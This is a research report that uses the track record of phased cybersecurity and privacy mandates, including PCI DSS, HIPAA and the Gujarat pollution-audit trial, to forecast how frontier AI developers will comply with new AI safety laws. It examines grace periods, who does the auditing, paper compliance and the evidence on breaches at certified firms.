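# What Phased Cybersecurity Mandates Predict About Compliance with Frontier AI Safety Rules

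## How phased mandates work and why firms comply early, late or only on paper

A phased mandate is a binding rule whose duties take effect in stages, on dates the rule-maker announces in advance. Rule-makers use phased mandates where a duty takes time and money to meet. Examples in security and privacy include the card networks' standard for shops that take payment cards, the US rules on electronic hospital records, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, and the certification programme for US defence contractors. Lawmakers now use them for artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all put duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold).

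Because these AI laws have almost no track record, a forecaster can use the older mandates, which have a long one, as a reference class, a set of past cases that gives a first estimate for a new case before its particulars are considered. The comparison is reasonable to try because in both settings a company knows far more about its own systems than any outsider, the technology changes faster than the rules, and private parties do much of the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly draws both models and warnings from food testing, aviation, financial auditing and penetration testing (paying people to break into one's own systems).

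The comparison still needs to be tested for each mandate, because a few rich AI developers may not behave like thousands of hospitals. Even the evidence on cybersecurity mandates is thinner than their long history suggests. Proudfoot and Madnick write in *Cybersecurity Regulation Development and Dissemination Deficiencies Harming Organizational Cybersecurity Outcomes* that researchers do not yet conclusively understand how cybersecurity regulation affects the organisations under it.

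### From adoption to enforcement

A mandate starts with adoption, when the legislature or regulator fixes the text. The grace period runs from adoption to the application date, when a duty first binds. Enforcement starts when a regulator can punish a breach, which may be on the application date or much later.

EU law also distinguishes between the date a regulation enters into force and the date it becomes applicable. A regulation usually enters into force on the twentieth day after publication. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, explains in *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?* that the rules have legal effects from then on but are not necessarily mandatory until the date of applicability.

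The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software products, takes effect in three stages. The EU institutions signed it on 23 October 2024. The chapter on the bodies that assess products applies from 11 June 2026, the duty to report exploited flaws and serious incidents from 11 September 2026, and everything else from 11 December 2027, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 66 - 71)*. The order makes sense because manufacturers cannot get certificates until the assessors have been approved.

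The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives manufacturers time to comply with new food labelling rules because reprinting labels costs money and manufacturers would rather do it once. It periodically sets a shared compliance date for these rules. In *Uniform Compliance Date for Food Labeling Regulations* (2024), it chose 1 January 2028 for every labelling rule it publishes in 2025 or 2026, which gives companies between one and three years' notice.

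Regulators can also deliberately delay enforcement after rules begin to apply. The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *What a grace period for AI companies means*, reported that the European Commission would be lenient with companies that signed its code of practice until full enforcement began a year later.

Firms that move early can sometimes be judged against a rule before it becomes mandatory. A US rule on how banks check their customers took effect on 11 July 2016 and became mandatory on 11 May 2018. BankersOnline's *Compliance Dates for New Due Diligence Regulation* advised that examiners would judge a programme from before July 2016 against the bank's own policies. After that date they would judge it against the regulation itself, although no bank yet had to comply.

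Governments can also postpone a mandate by moving, suspending or dropping its announced application date. On his first day as president in 2017, Donald Trump told federal agencies to delay for 60 days any published rule that had not yet taken effect. TRG's *Responding To Freeze Memos* (2017), a guide for officials who write such rules, describes these memos as typical for a new administration. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of the AI Act's dates. Firms know this, and it affects how seriously they take a date two years away.

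### Who checks, and how firms respond

Suppose a city announces in January that every rented flat must have a working smoke alarm by the end of the following year. The city could check compliance in three ways. Under self-assessment, the regulated party judges and reports its own compliance, so each landlord would sign a form confirming that the alarms work. Under third-party assessment, each landlord would need a certificate from an electrician, whom the landlord would normally choose and pay. Under government inspection, the city would send its own inspectors.

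One landlord fits her alarms that spring, about twenty months before she has to. This is anticipatory compliance, a real change in practice well before the application date. Another calls an electrician in the last week of December, when many other landlords are calling too. His compliance is deadline-driven, even if the alarm goes up a few weeks late. A third signs the form but leaves a dead alarm on the ceiling. This is paper compliance, which means having a document, score or certificate for a duty that has not been met in practice. An official who only counts forms cannot distinguish between the three landlords.

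Self-assessment is cheap and covers everything, but organisations may judge themselves inaccurately. *Convergence and Divergence of Regulatory Compliance and Cybersecurity* (Marotta and Madnick, 2020) compared eight interview-based cases. One, from the electricity sector in Western Europe, raised the concern that an organisation may overplay its strengths or dwell too much on its weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example from aviation, in which regulators deferred too much to the manufacturer's own certification and commercial pressure overrode safety.

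The usual remedy is to hire an outside auditor, but how well this works depends a great deal on who hires the auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to file a yearly audit, and each plant picks and pays its own auditor. The system had decent safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could decertify auditors who cheated. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent technicians to measure the same pollutants at the same places. At plants under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Audits often sold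 for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

The researchers randomly chose half of the 473 plants in the trial and assigned each an auditor. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the work, technicians re-checked a random 20% of readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False passes fell by 80%. The plants also cut their pollution, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the effect of each one is unknown, and a pollution reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about a company's security. But the field otherwise relies on interviews and correlations, while this trial was randomised and measured the effect on both the auditors' reports and the pollution.

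Outside assessors can also be independent but know too little. In another of Marotta and Madnick's cases, external auditors understood the systems less well than the people who ran them, which created a false sense of security.

Government inspection removes the conflict of interest but faces a shortage of inspectors. Gujarat's courts introduced private audits because inspection seemed to have failed; the state regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants. Brundage and colleagues expect the same shortage in frontier AI because most governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists. They propose that private auditors do the work while public bodies accredit them and punish negligence. That approach depends heavily on the assessor market, meaning the supply of and demand for qualified outside assessors, and who pays and accredits them.

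### What firms do with the waiting time

Grace periods are meant to give firms time to prepare, and some do. The US Clean Power Plan, which set emission rates for power plants, became final in August 2015 but never took effect because lawsuits and a new administration stopped it. Research described in The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* (2018) found that the plan still prompted proactive climate action.

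Other firms use the time to fight or avoid the rule. As regulators negotiated Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, the affected banks lobbied against it, changed their financial reporting and altered their business models to reduce their exposure to it, according to Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues in *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*. Using monthly US sales from 1991 to 2015, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found that buyers of heavy trucks brought purchases forward to get trucks built before the 2007 pollution standards. *Follow the Pipeline*, the broadest of these studies, matches the rules that US federal agencies have proposed since 1995 to the firms they would affect. It finds that the more exposed firms spent more on lobbying, built up cash and cut capital investment. Early activity is therefore a poor sign of early compliance, and a rise in a firm's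 "regulatory spending" may reflect lobbying.

Rushed compliance seems to be lower in quality as well as late. Grande Herrera studied rules that required more independent directors on company boards, and found that the independent directors firms hired during the compliance period were more likely to be fired and stayed for less time. Grande Herrera also identified "label compliers", whose managerial quality was lower afterwards.

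The best-known account of paper compliance is Waldman's (2020) *Privacy Law's False Promise*, which drew on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and vendors to argue that trainings, audits and paper trails had come to be treated as compliance with the law. US law can reward paper compliance. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* describes how a company can reduce or escape liability in several areas of law by showing an "effective" internal compliance structure, although there is little evidence that such structures deter misconduct.

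Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) quotes a critic of this pessimistic view, who called it a false conclusion that assessments do not work. A privacy lawyer in the same article described companies building new internal structures as the laws arrived. Both views could be true of different firms. Interviews can show that some firms comply only on paper and how that feels from inside, but not how common it is.

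### A small model of the timing decision

The sum below is this report's own illustration. The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, and serve only to show which quantities matter.

Let C be the cost of complying now and b the benefit of being early, so that early action costs C − b. A firm that waits is betting on a postponement, which comes with probability q and, in this simple version, makes the cost go away. If the date holds, the firm buys the same work in the rush at a price that has risen by a fraction g. With probability m it cannot find an assessor, misses the date and loses L (a contract, say). Early action pays if

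$$C - b < (1 - q)\,[\,C(1 + g) + mL\,]$$

If C = 100, b = 5, g = 0.2, m = 0.1 and L = 300, acting early costs 95. Waiting costs 120 + 30 = 150 if the date holds and nothing if it doesn't, so it costs 150(1 − q) on average, where q is the chance that the date doesn't hold. Acting early is therefore cheaper only if q is below about 0.37.

| Change to the numbers | Early action pays if q is below |
|---|---|
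| None | 0.37 |
| No benefit from being early (b = 0) | 0.33 |
| Plenty of assessors (m = 0) | 0.21 |
| Severe shortage of assessors (m = 0.3) | 0.55 |
| No shortage and no price rise (m = 0, g = 0) | 0.05 |

In the last row, where a firm expects no queue and no rush, even a 6% chance that the rule goes away is enough reason to wait.

Of the 41,000 proposals in *Follow the Pipeline*, only two-thirds became final rules, after two years on average, which suggests a q of one third for proposals. At that value, waiting costs 100 and acting early costs 95, so the two options are nearly equal. Once a rule-maker has adopted a rule, the chance that it dies should be lower, though freeze memos show that it is above zero.

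The benefit b is harder to measure. *Regulation as opportunity* (2026) found that large US lenders and payment networks that did more business in Europe, and so were more exposed to the GDPR, had larger rises in revenue and operating income after the regulation arrived. Being ready for the regulation may have caused these gains, or firms that were already big in Europe may have had a few good years for other reasons.

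This calculation makes two simplifications. First, it treats a postponed duty as cancelled, which makes waiting look better than it often is, because a postponement often only delays the duty. If the firm ends up paying the ordinary 100 a year later, waiting never costs less than 100, and acting early at 95 is always cheaper (ignoring interest). Waiting is therefore mostly a bet that the duty will shrink or disappear. Second, the calculation treats m and q as independent, but they probably move together. A rule-maker who sees too few assessors has a reason to move the deadline, and the US defence certification programme has had both a shortage of assessors and a suspended deadline. A shortage that should push firms to act early may instead persuade them to wait.

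A firm can also comply only on paper, by writing a document that describes the control without putting the control in place. The document costs 20. With a 5% chance of a fine of 200, the expected cost is 20 + 10 = 30, against 95 for real compliance. Real compliance is cheaper only if the chance of being caught exceeds 37.5%, the point where 20 + 200p passes 95, with p as that chance. If the chance stays at 5%, the fine has to exceed 1,500 for real compliance to be cheaper.

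Real firms also care about the harm a control prevents. In this example, a firm that expects working controls to save it more than 65 in breach losses will comply whatever the regulator does. But much of the damage from a breach falls on other people, as *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 field studies, points out, and a company does not count their losses. The Gujarat trial suggests that a modest chance of detection may be enough, since a 20% chance of a re-check, together with the other changes, made auditors far more honest.

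### What each kind of evidence is worth

There are five kinds of evidence on whether a mandate changed practice. From weakest to strongest, they are vendor surveys, firms' own scores, audits that the firm pays for, outside scans, and audits with independent re-checks, which hardly ever exist. Breach records are evidence of whether anyone was safer, which is a separate question.

Vendor surveys of readiness are run by companies that sell security or compliance products. Florêncio and Herley's *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* is the classic warning about a related kind of survey, which asks about losses. If one person in a sample of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, the average loss is $50 a person, which becomes a $10 billion estimate across some 200 million adults. Refusals to answer also distort the results. If half of the victims reply but only a tenth of everyone else does, the sample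 holds five times as many victims as it should. A yes-or-no question about readiness limits the effect of one extreme answer, since each reply counts once. But nobody verifies the replies, and refusals can still skew the results, since the firms furthest behind are probably not the keenest to answer.

Firms' own scores have the same trouble with honesty, and they also tend to record only whether a control exists. Insurers interviewed for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) stressed that having a control does not establish that it works. They said that insurers gather little or no information between writing a policy and renewing it, and some renewal forms asked large clients only whether their business had changed or they had made a claim. The gap between having a control and running it well can be large. Multi-factor authentication (a second code or device prompt at login) cut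 the risk of compromise by 99% in a study of Microsoft accounts covered by the review *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, but it ranked last when the broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations. Marsh tested one control at a time, which can produce spurious results, and its clients may face tougher attackers. The review still concludes that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that mandates for specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. If that is right, even firms that truthfully report having the required controls will gain less safety than legislators hope.

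An audit brings in somebody with access and a reputation to lose, but the Gujarat case shows that these can be weak safeguards when the audited firm pays the auditor. Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues think parts of an AI audit's conclusions may mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

Outside scans examine a firm's systems from the internet, so the results don't depend on the firm's own account of its security. They can measure some important things, such as how fast a firm installs security patches, which was among the best predictors of insurance claims in the review. But they cover only internet-facing systems, mainly web and mail servers. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a choice between good data on part of the network and poor data on all of it. Researchers also tend to study what scans can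 reach, so controls deep inside a firm look unproven when nobody has examined them properly.

Breach records measure the outcome people care about, and they exist largely because notification laws force firms to disclose breaches. They are hard to interpret, though. Financial firms invest in the best controls and still suffer many attacks because they hold money, so a naive comparison would make good controls look harmful. Size also outweighs nearly every other factor. Among shared web-hosting providers, one study in the review found that the number of addresses and domains a provider managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, while dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A drop in breaches after a mandate is therefore weak evidence on its own that the mandate worked, and it is more convincing when scans of the same firms showed improvement first.

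## Payment card security: dated deadlines, fines and certified firms that were breached

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules for every business that stores, processes or transmits payment card data. Card companies created it, rather than a legislature. They agreed on joint rules for stored data in 2004. They told merchants to hire independent auditors after a breach at the processor CardSystems Solutions exposed more than 40 million accounts, according to Business Travel News' *Merchants Accept Data Rules Card Companies Insist on Payment Security Standards*. In September 2006, five card companies founded a council to maintain the standard.

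The council writes the rules, and the card networks enforce them by contract. A shop that takes cards needs a bank to handle the payments, and that bank is contractually responsible for the shop's compliance, according to Computerwoche's *Visa USA adds financial component to security program*. If the shop doesn't comply, Visa fines the bank, which can pass the fine on to the shop.

Visa sorts merchants into four levels by their yearly number of Visa transactions. The largest, with more than 6 million, need a yearly on-site assessment from an outside firm that they choose and pay, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. Many smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire.

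### Visa's deadlines and what they moved

In December 2006 Visa announced a programme aimed at its 1,200 largest US merchants, which accounted for about two-thirds of its US volume. It set aside up to $20 million for the banks of merchants that validated their compliance early. Banks would receive the full payment if the merchant validated by 31 March 2007 and a smaller one if it did so by 31 August. The deadline was 30 September 2007 for the largest merchants and 31 December for medium-sized ones (1 to 6 million transactions). After that, a bank would pay a monthly fine for each merchant that had not validated, and the merchant would lose access to lower transaction fees.

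Visa (2008) reported that the share of the largest merchants that were compliant rose from about 12% in March 2006 to 77% at the end of 2007. Visa's interim counts, reported in the trade press, show when the increase happened.

| Count | Largest merchants | Medium-sized merchants |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | about 12% | |
| December 2006 | 36% | 15% |
| July 2007 | 40% | one-third |
| October 2007 | 65% | 43% |
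| 31 December 2007 | 77% | 62% |
| 31 March 2008 | 77% | 78% |

Visa credited its mix of incentives, education and fines for the whole 65-point rise, but 24 of those points came before it announced the programme. It was already fining banks by then, charging them $3.4 million in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006.

Visa's payments for early validation seem to have had little effect on the largest merchants. The share that had validated was 36% in December and, as eWeek reported, 35% in May, after the date for the full payment had passed. Visa paid the banks, not the merchants, and the list of merchants may have changed between counts. The share then rose 25 points between July and the October count. Schuman (2007) pointed out in *Visa* that more than a third of the largest merchants had still missed the deadline.

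The staggered deadlines provide a rough test of whether the dates mattered. From July to October the largest merchants gained 25 points and the medium-sized ones about 10. In the following quarter, when the medium-sized merchants' deadline fell, they gained 19 points and the largest gained 12. A general rise in concern about security would not easily explain why each group sped up around its own date. But some of the growth would probably have happened without the deadlines. Digital Transactions reported that 54% of the smaller online merchants, which neither deadline covered, had also validated by the end of 2007.

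Visa also softened the programme at the last moment. According to a bank memo quoted in eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats*, merchants that missed the deadline would lose only the best fee tier, instead of all the reduced tiers as originally planned. The firms furthest behind therefore gained something by waiting, though less than a postponement would have given them.

The fee penalty may still have mattered more than the fines. Fines of $25,000 a month come to $300,000 a year, which is five cents per transaction for a merchant with 6 million transactions a year and a twentieth of a cent for a chain with 600 million. A fee penalty grows with the number of sales, so it costs a big chain far more.

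The deadlines eventually brought in nearly all large and medium-sized merchants. American Banker's *No Dramatic Change In Merchant PCI Compliance* reports a later Visa count in which 96% of the largest merchants and 94% of the medium-sized ones had validated their compliance.

It is harder to say how much security improved with validation. Visa particularly wanted merchants to stop storing magnetic-stripe data, which thieves can use to clone cards. In July 2007, when only 40% of the largest merchants had validated, 96% confirmed that they no longer kept prohibited data, according to The Green Sheet's *Visa's vigilance pays off, PCI compliance takes off* (2007). By the end of the year, more than 99% of large and medium-sized merchants had confirmed this. A critic quoted in SC Magazine in 2008 said that most of the large merchants had not identified everywhere their card data was stored. If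 he was right, many of them could not have known whether their answer was true. He offered no count, so the 99% is best treated as an unchecked self-assessment.

### What happens between annual checks

The best evidence on whether firms stay compliant comes from Verizon, the US telecoms company, which also runs one of the largest PCI assessment businesses. Verizon sells help with staying compliant, so alarming figures are good for its sales. But such figures also cast doubt on the annual certificates that it and its competitors issue, which makes outright exaggeration a little less likely.

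Verizon measures the share of firms that meet every applicable requirement at an interim check, some months before the annual assessment is due. Nearly all of these firms had passed an earlier assessment (Verizon, *The state of PCI DSS compliance*, 2022), so a failure usually means that something has lapsed. Verizon's early reports found about 22% of firms fully compliant, and its *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (2015) found just over 20%. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), the latest edition, covers the next nine years. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and averages the missing controls over only the firms that failed.

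| Year | Fully compliant at interim check | Average share of controls missing, all firms | Approximate share missing, failing firms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% | 13% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% | 13% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% | 15% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% | 11% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% | 11% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% | 7% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% | 10% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% | 5% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% | 5% |

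Full compliance fell to 14.3%, but the firms that failed had smaller lapses. In 2023 the average failing firm missed about 5% of its controls, compared with about 13% in 2015. Full compliance is a strict test, because the version of the standard in force until 2024 had 252 detailed requirements and a firm that missed one of them failed.

The worst gaps in 2023 were in basic security work. Assessors found deficient vulnerability scan records at 38.5% of firms, and 24.6% failed the requirement to install security patches on time. Slow patching matters because it is linked to insurance claims.

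The sample is also weak. Verizon's percentages for 2023 fit a sample of about 63 firms (14.3% is 9 out of 63, and the other figures for the year match). If those firms were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 25%. In 2018, by contrast, Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. Verizon calls its 2021 data unreliable, does not claim that any year is representative, and attributes the 2020 improvement mostly to a larger share of firms from the Asia-Pacific region. It also suspects that moving to a new version of the standard distracted firms from the old one in 2023.

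The year-to-year changes therefore mean little, but the overall lapse rate is more reliable. In eight of the nine years, between about 45% and 85% of previously certified firms had at least one lapse at the interim check. The lowest share was 44.6%, in 2016. In the presentation *Beyond PCI*, Breat, a Verizon assessor, describes a "peak and valley" curve in which compliance climbs before each assessment and sinks after it, and calls the result an illusion of security.

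Version 4.0 of the standard is partly an attempt to fix this. The council published it in March 2022 and retired the old version two years later. Verizon found that, despite the notice, some firms were still working on the transition after the March 2024 deadline. Verizon (2023) counts 64 new requirements in the update, and those with a later date became binding on 31 March 2025. Several require firms to show they can quickly find and repair a control that has lapsed. Others require merchants to list, authorise and monitor the scripts on their payment pages, because thieves were using such scripts to copy card numbers as customers typed them. Verizon's figures stop at 2023, so they cannot show whether firms met the 2025 date or whether controls now last longer.

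### Two certified firms, Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants, had passed its security assessment five years running, most recently in April 2008. Intruders entered its payment processing system that May. Heartland said, in a statement reprinted in *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009), that it had made no significant changes between the assessment and the intrusion. It disclosed the breach on 20 January 2009. The attackers had put malicious software on its processing systems, which the certificate was meant to cover.

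In March Visa removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay from its public list of compliant processors. RBS WorldPay had passed its assessment in June 2008 and was breached later that year. The Green Sheet reported at the time that Visa did not disclose its reasons. Heartland was back on the list by early May, according to Dark Reading's *Heartland Payment Systems' PCI Compliance Is Reinstated* (2009).

Target, one of the largest US retailers, was certified in September 2013, according to its chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel. In November and December, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. IBTimes UK, summarising a report by US Senate staff, described automated warnings that intruders were installing malware and others that showed how they would take the data out. Target did not respond to them. An assessor's confirmation that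 a company has a monitoring system is poor evidence of whether staff will act on its alerts during the Christmas rush.

### Were the firms compliant when the attackers got in?

Visa responded in 2009 that it had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. Dissent (2009), who runs a blog on data breaches, reported both this claim and criticism of it. Verizon (2017) made a similar claim about every payment card breach it had investigated, and added that the breached firms scored lower on 10 of the standard's 12 main requirements.

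This is partly a matter of definition. PCI DSS requires firms to monitor their systems and respond to incidents, so a firm that ignores its alarms is arguably breaking the standard at that moment, even if it was certified recently. The standard also has more than 200 requirements, and an investigator who arrives after a theft will usually find one that the firm missed.

But the claim is still informative. Suppose breaches struck firms at random, regardless of compliance. If half of all firms were fully compliant, as in 2015 to 2017, the chance that ten breached firms would all be non-compliant is about one in a thousand. If only 14% were compliant, as in 2023, the chance is about one in five, and the same finding would be very weak evidence. Verizon made its statement when the share was 55%, so the pattern was probably not luck unless it had investigated only a handful of breaches. Verizon's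 result on the 10 requirements supports the same conclusion.

The comparison is still biased in the industry's favour, because a routine assessor looks at a sample of systems, while a breach investigator knows that something went wrong and keeps looking. Firms that neglect the standard probably neglect other security work too, which would produce the same pattern even if the standard did nothing. Lapses and breaches appear to go together, but nobody has established how much of the link is causal.

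Even if the industry is entirely right, its reply defends the standard by conceding that certificates can be unreliable. Heartland was breached one month after it passed its assessment. Perhaps its controls lapsed within that month, in which case a certificate meant to last a year was out of date within weeks. Perhaps nothing had changed, as Heartland said, and the assessor had missed a flaw in April. Or perhaps Heartland was compliant and the standard was not enough, which Visa denied. In all three cases, a bank that relied on the certificate in May would have been misled. Visa (2013) was still telling merchants that validation "certifies that cardholder data is being safely handled" at their premises.

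Visa also had an interest in the answer, because it ran the list, helped write the rules, and had reason to worry about lawsuits over a breach at a firm it had listed as safe. Electronic Payments International suggested at the time that Visa may have removed the firms to protect itself legally. That is speculation, but Visa kept its findings private, so outsiders could not check them.

The losses are also much larger than the fines. Heartland set aside $139.4 million for its breach, including a settlement of nearly $60 million with Visa, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems*. Target reported costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*. That equals more than 800 years of fines at Visa's top monthly rate. A 1% yearly chance of a loss that size has an expected cost of about $2.5 million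 a year, eight times the $300,000 in fines. Settlements like Heartland's also make the breached firm pay for some of the harm to others. But a breach is uncertain and has no date, and in 2007 the approach of a much smaller penalty with a fixed date got the largest merchants to validate.

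## US hospitals: voluntary security investment, required investment and attestation

US health law leaves providers to do most of the checking themselves, whereas the card networks made large merchants pay an outside firm to do it. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a Security Rule for electronic patient records in 2003, which most providers had to comply with from 2005. Researchers have compared hospitals that invested in security by choice with hospitals that invested under legal pressure, and this comparison is the most direct test of whether a mandate produces as much safety as voluntary effort.

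### A flexible rule, then payments for attesting

The Security Rule requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards but names no technologies, and each provider decides which measures are reasonable and appropriate for it. A provider must carry out a risk analysis, which identifies the threats to its electronic patient data and the weaknesses in its systems, and then take steps to reduce those risks, which the rule calls risk management. The other requirements build on these two duties. The rule does not require an outside assessor to check either one.

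The HITECH Act of 2009 raised the penalties, required providers to report breaches and told HHS to run periodic audits. It also paid hospitals to adopt electronic records. To collect these "meaningful use" payments, a hospital had to attest that it met a list of standards, one of which was completing a security risk analysis. So the government was paying hospitals partly to declare that they had done something the law already required. An attestation of this kind is a self-assessment with consequences, like the signed certifications that financial regulators use.

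In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) counted how many of ten security technologies, from firewalls to iris scanners, each hospital had in service, which gives a rough picture of when hospitals acted. The average rose from 1.0 in 2005 to 4.6 in 2012. Most of the growth came in two jumps of about 1.5 technologies each, one between 2005 and 2006, just after the rule became binding, and the other between 2009 and 2010, just after HITECH.

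That looks like deadline-driven compliance, but the data are questionable. An average of one technology is implausibly low when the list includes antivirus software. The average also fell to 3.9 in 2013, which is suspicious because hospitals rarely remove firewalls. Some of the jumps may come from changes in how the database recorded the technologies.

### What auditors found eleven years later

In 2016 and 2017 HHS audited 166 providers, insurers and data processors, along with 41 of their contractors. It randomly assigned 63 of the 166 to an audit of risk analysis and risk management, and the other 103 to an audit of privacy and breach notification. Each had ten business days to send its documents, which auditors scored from 1 (compliant) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt). The table counts a score of 1 or 2 as adequate and leaves out organisations to which a duty did not apply. The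 scores come from HHS's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020).

| Duty | Organisations scored | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Notify patients of a breach in time | 96 | 76% |
| Post the privacy notice on the website | 100 | 75% |
| Put the required content in the privacy notice | 103 | 35% |
| Put the required content in breach notices | 98 | 30% |
| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 11% |
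| Risk analysis | 63 | 14% |
| Risk management | 63 | 6% |

None of the 63 got the top score for risk analysis, and nine got a 2. That fraction happens to match Verizon's compliance figure for 2023, and it has the same wide margin of error. Thirteen showed no serious attempt. HHS's example of a 4 was an organisation that had copied its policies directly from an association's template. The contractors did little better, with 17% adequate on risk analysis and 12% on risk management.

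Organisations complied best with simple duties that outsiders could check, such as posting a notice. Public visibility did not ensure full compliance, though, since almost all the privacy notices lacked some required content.

These figures describe health care in general better than they describe hospitals. Only 25 of the 166 were hospitals, and half were individual practices or similar providers. HHS also left out organisations it was already investigating, which probably makes compliance look better than it was. Because the auditors read documents, the results could reflect the quality of a provider's records rather than its security. However, HHS had found the same weakness in compliance in its 2012 audits, which included site visits.

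The auditors checked whether providers met the legal duty, not whether their attestations were true, so the results do not give a rate of false attestation. But unless the providers that attested were far better than the rest, many of them attested to analyses that would have failed this audit.

### Voluntary investment and legal pressure

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, distinguished security investments made before any breach (proactive) from those made in response to one (reactive). Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* gives their sample as 2,386 US hospitals over five years. They used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the rate at which hospitals suffer a first or further breach.

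In the version of the model that values each hospital's controls in dollars, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a breach rate about 4% lower, while reactive investment made no detectable difference. For hospitals under legal pressure, the reduction for proactive investment was only about 0.9%. The Security Rule already covered the whole sample, so this comparison must rely on other laws that applied only to some hospitals or in some years.

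The estimate of how much legal pressure reduces the benefit of proactive investment matters most for predicting what a mandate will do, but it is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost none of the benefit to all of it. Kwon and Johnson also estimated the dollar values of investment, using vendors' typical prices and each hospital's size. They report consistent results when counting controls instead.

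In the same model, however, legal pressure was associated with a breach rate about 79% lower for a hospital with no security investment. The law therefore appears to have helped the hospitals that were doing least, while each dollar of voluntary investment bought less protection under it. A summary that reports only the weaker effect of required investment makes mandates look less effective than the study suggests.

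Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a seminar note on the study, gives one explanation for the weaker effect, which is that a hospital facing a mandate may work through the mandate's list of requirements instead of analysing its own threats. According to the note, proactive investment was also associated with smaller breaches and lower notification costs, and investment was more effective against outside attacks than against failures by insiders.

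### Attestation and later breaches

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage of meaningful use with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how breaches changed in each group. This design is stronger than a plain comparison because it removes the effect of any difference between the groups that stays constant over time.

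Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation was not linked to deliberate breaches by insiders.

The drop in outside breaches is consistent with a one-off clean-up before attestation. The early rise in accidents may have come from staff making mistakes with unfamiliar record systems, or from hospitals starting to notice and report accidents they had previously missed. Attestation also covered much more than the security risk analysis, so the study cannot isolate the effect of that requirement. If a hospital was already improving when it attested, the estimated effect of attestation would include that improvement.

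An earlier study of 243 hospitals, Kwon and Johnson's *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), found that perceived compliance did not affect actual security in hospitals with mature security operations. A breach, however, led hospitals to rate their own compliance lower.

### Hospitals that adopt security for show

Angst and colleagues looked for paper compliance, which they call symbolic adoption. Their nine years of records cover 3,998 hospitals in 2005, rising to 5,882 in 2013, and include 938 breaches. Such data don't show symbolic adoption directly, so they used a statistical model that sorts hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over time. They labelled the group whose chance rose steeply symbolic and the flatter group substantive, then checked which hospitals fell into each.

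Hospitals in the symbolic group were more likely to be small, old, for-profit and religious and to belong to smaller hospital chains, and less likely to be teaching hospitals. By 2013, their chance of a breach, as estimated by the model, was 38 percentage points higher than the substantive group's.

Given that gap, the symbolic group must be small. Only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013, so if the model fits that total, the group can include no more than about one hospital in eighteen. HHS's auditors found inadequate risk analyses at 86% of the organisations they checked, so the symbolic group and the audit findings cannot be measures of the same thing. The model may have picked out a few hospitals with repeated breaches, which could have causes other than symbolic adoption.

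According to the abstract, symbolic adoption makes security investment less effective, but the published coefficients only weakly support this. Across all hospitals, those with more security technologies had more breaches. The coefficients imply that in 2013 each extra technology was associated with about 70% higher odds of a breach in the substantive group and about 40% higher odds in the symbolic group. The groups clearly differed in how often they were breached, but it is much less clear that they differed in how effective their technology was.

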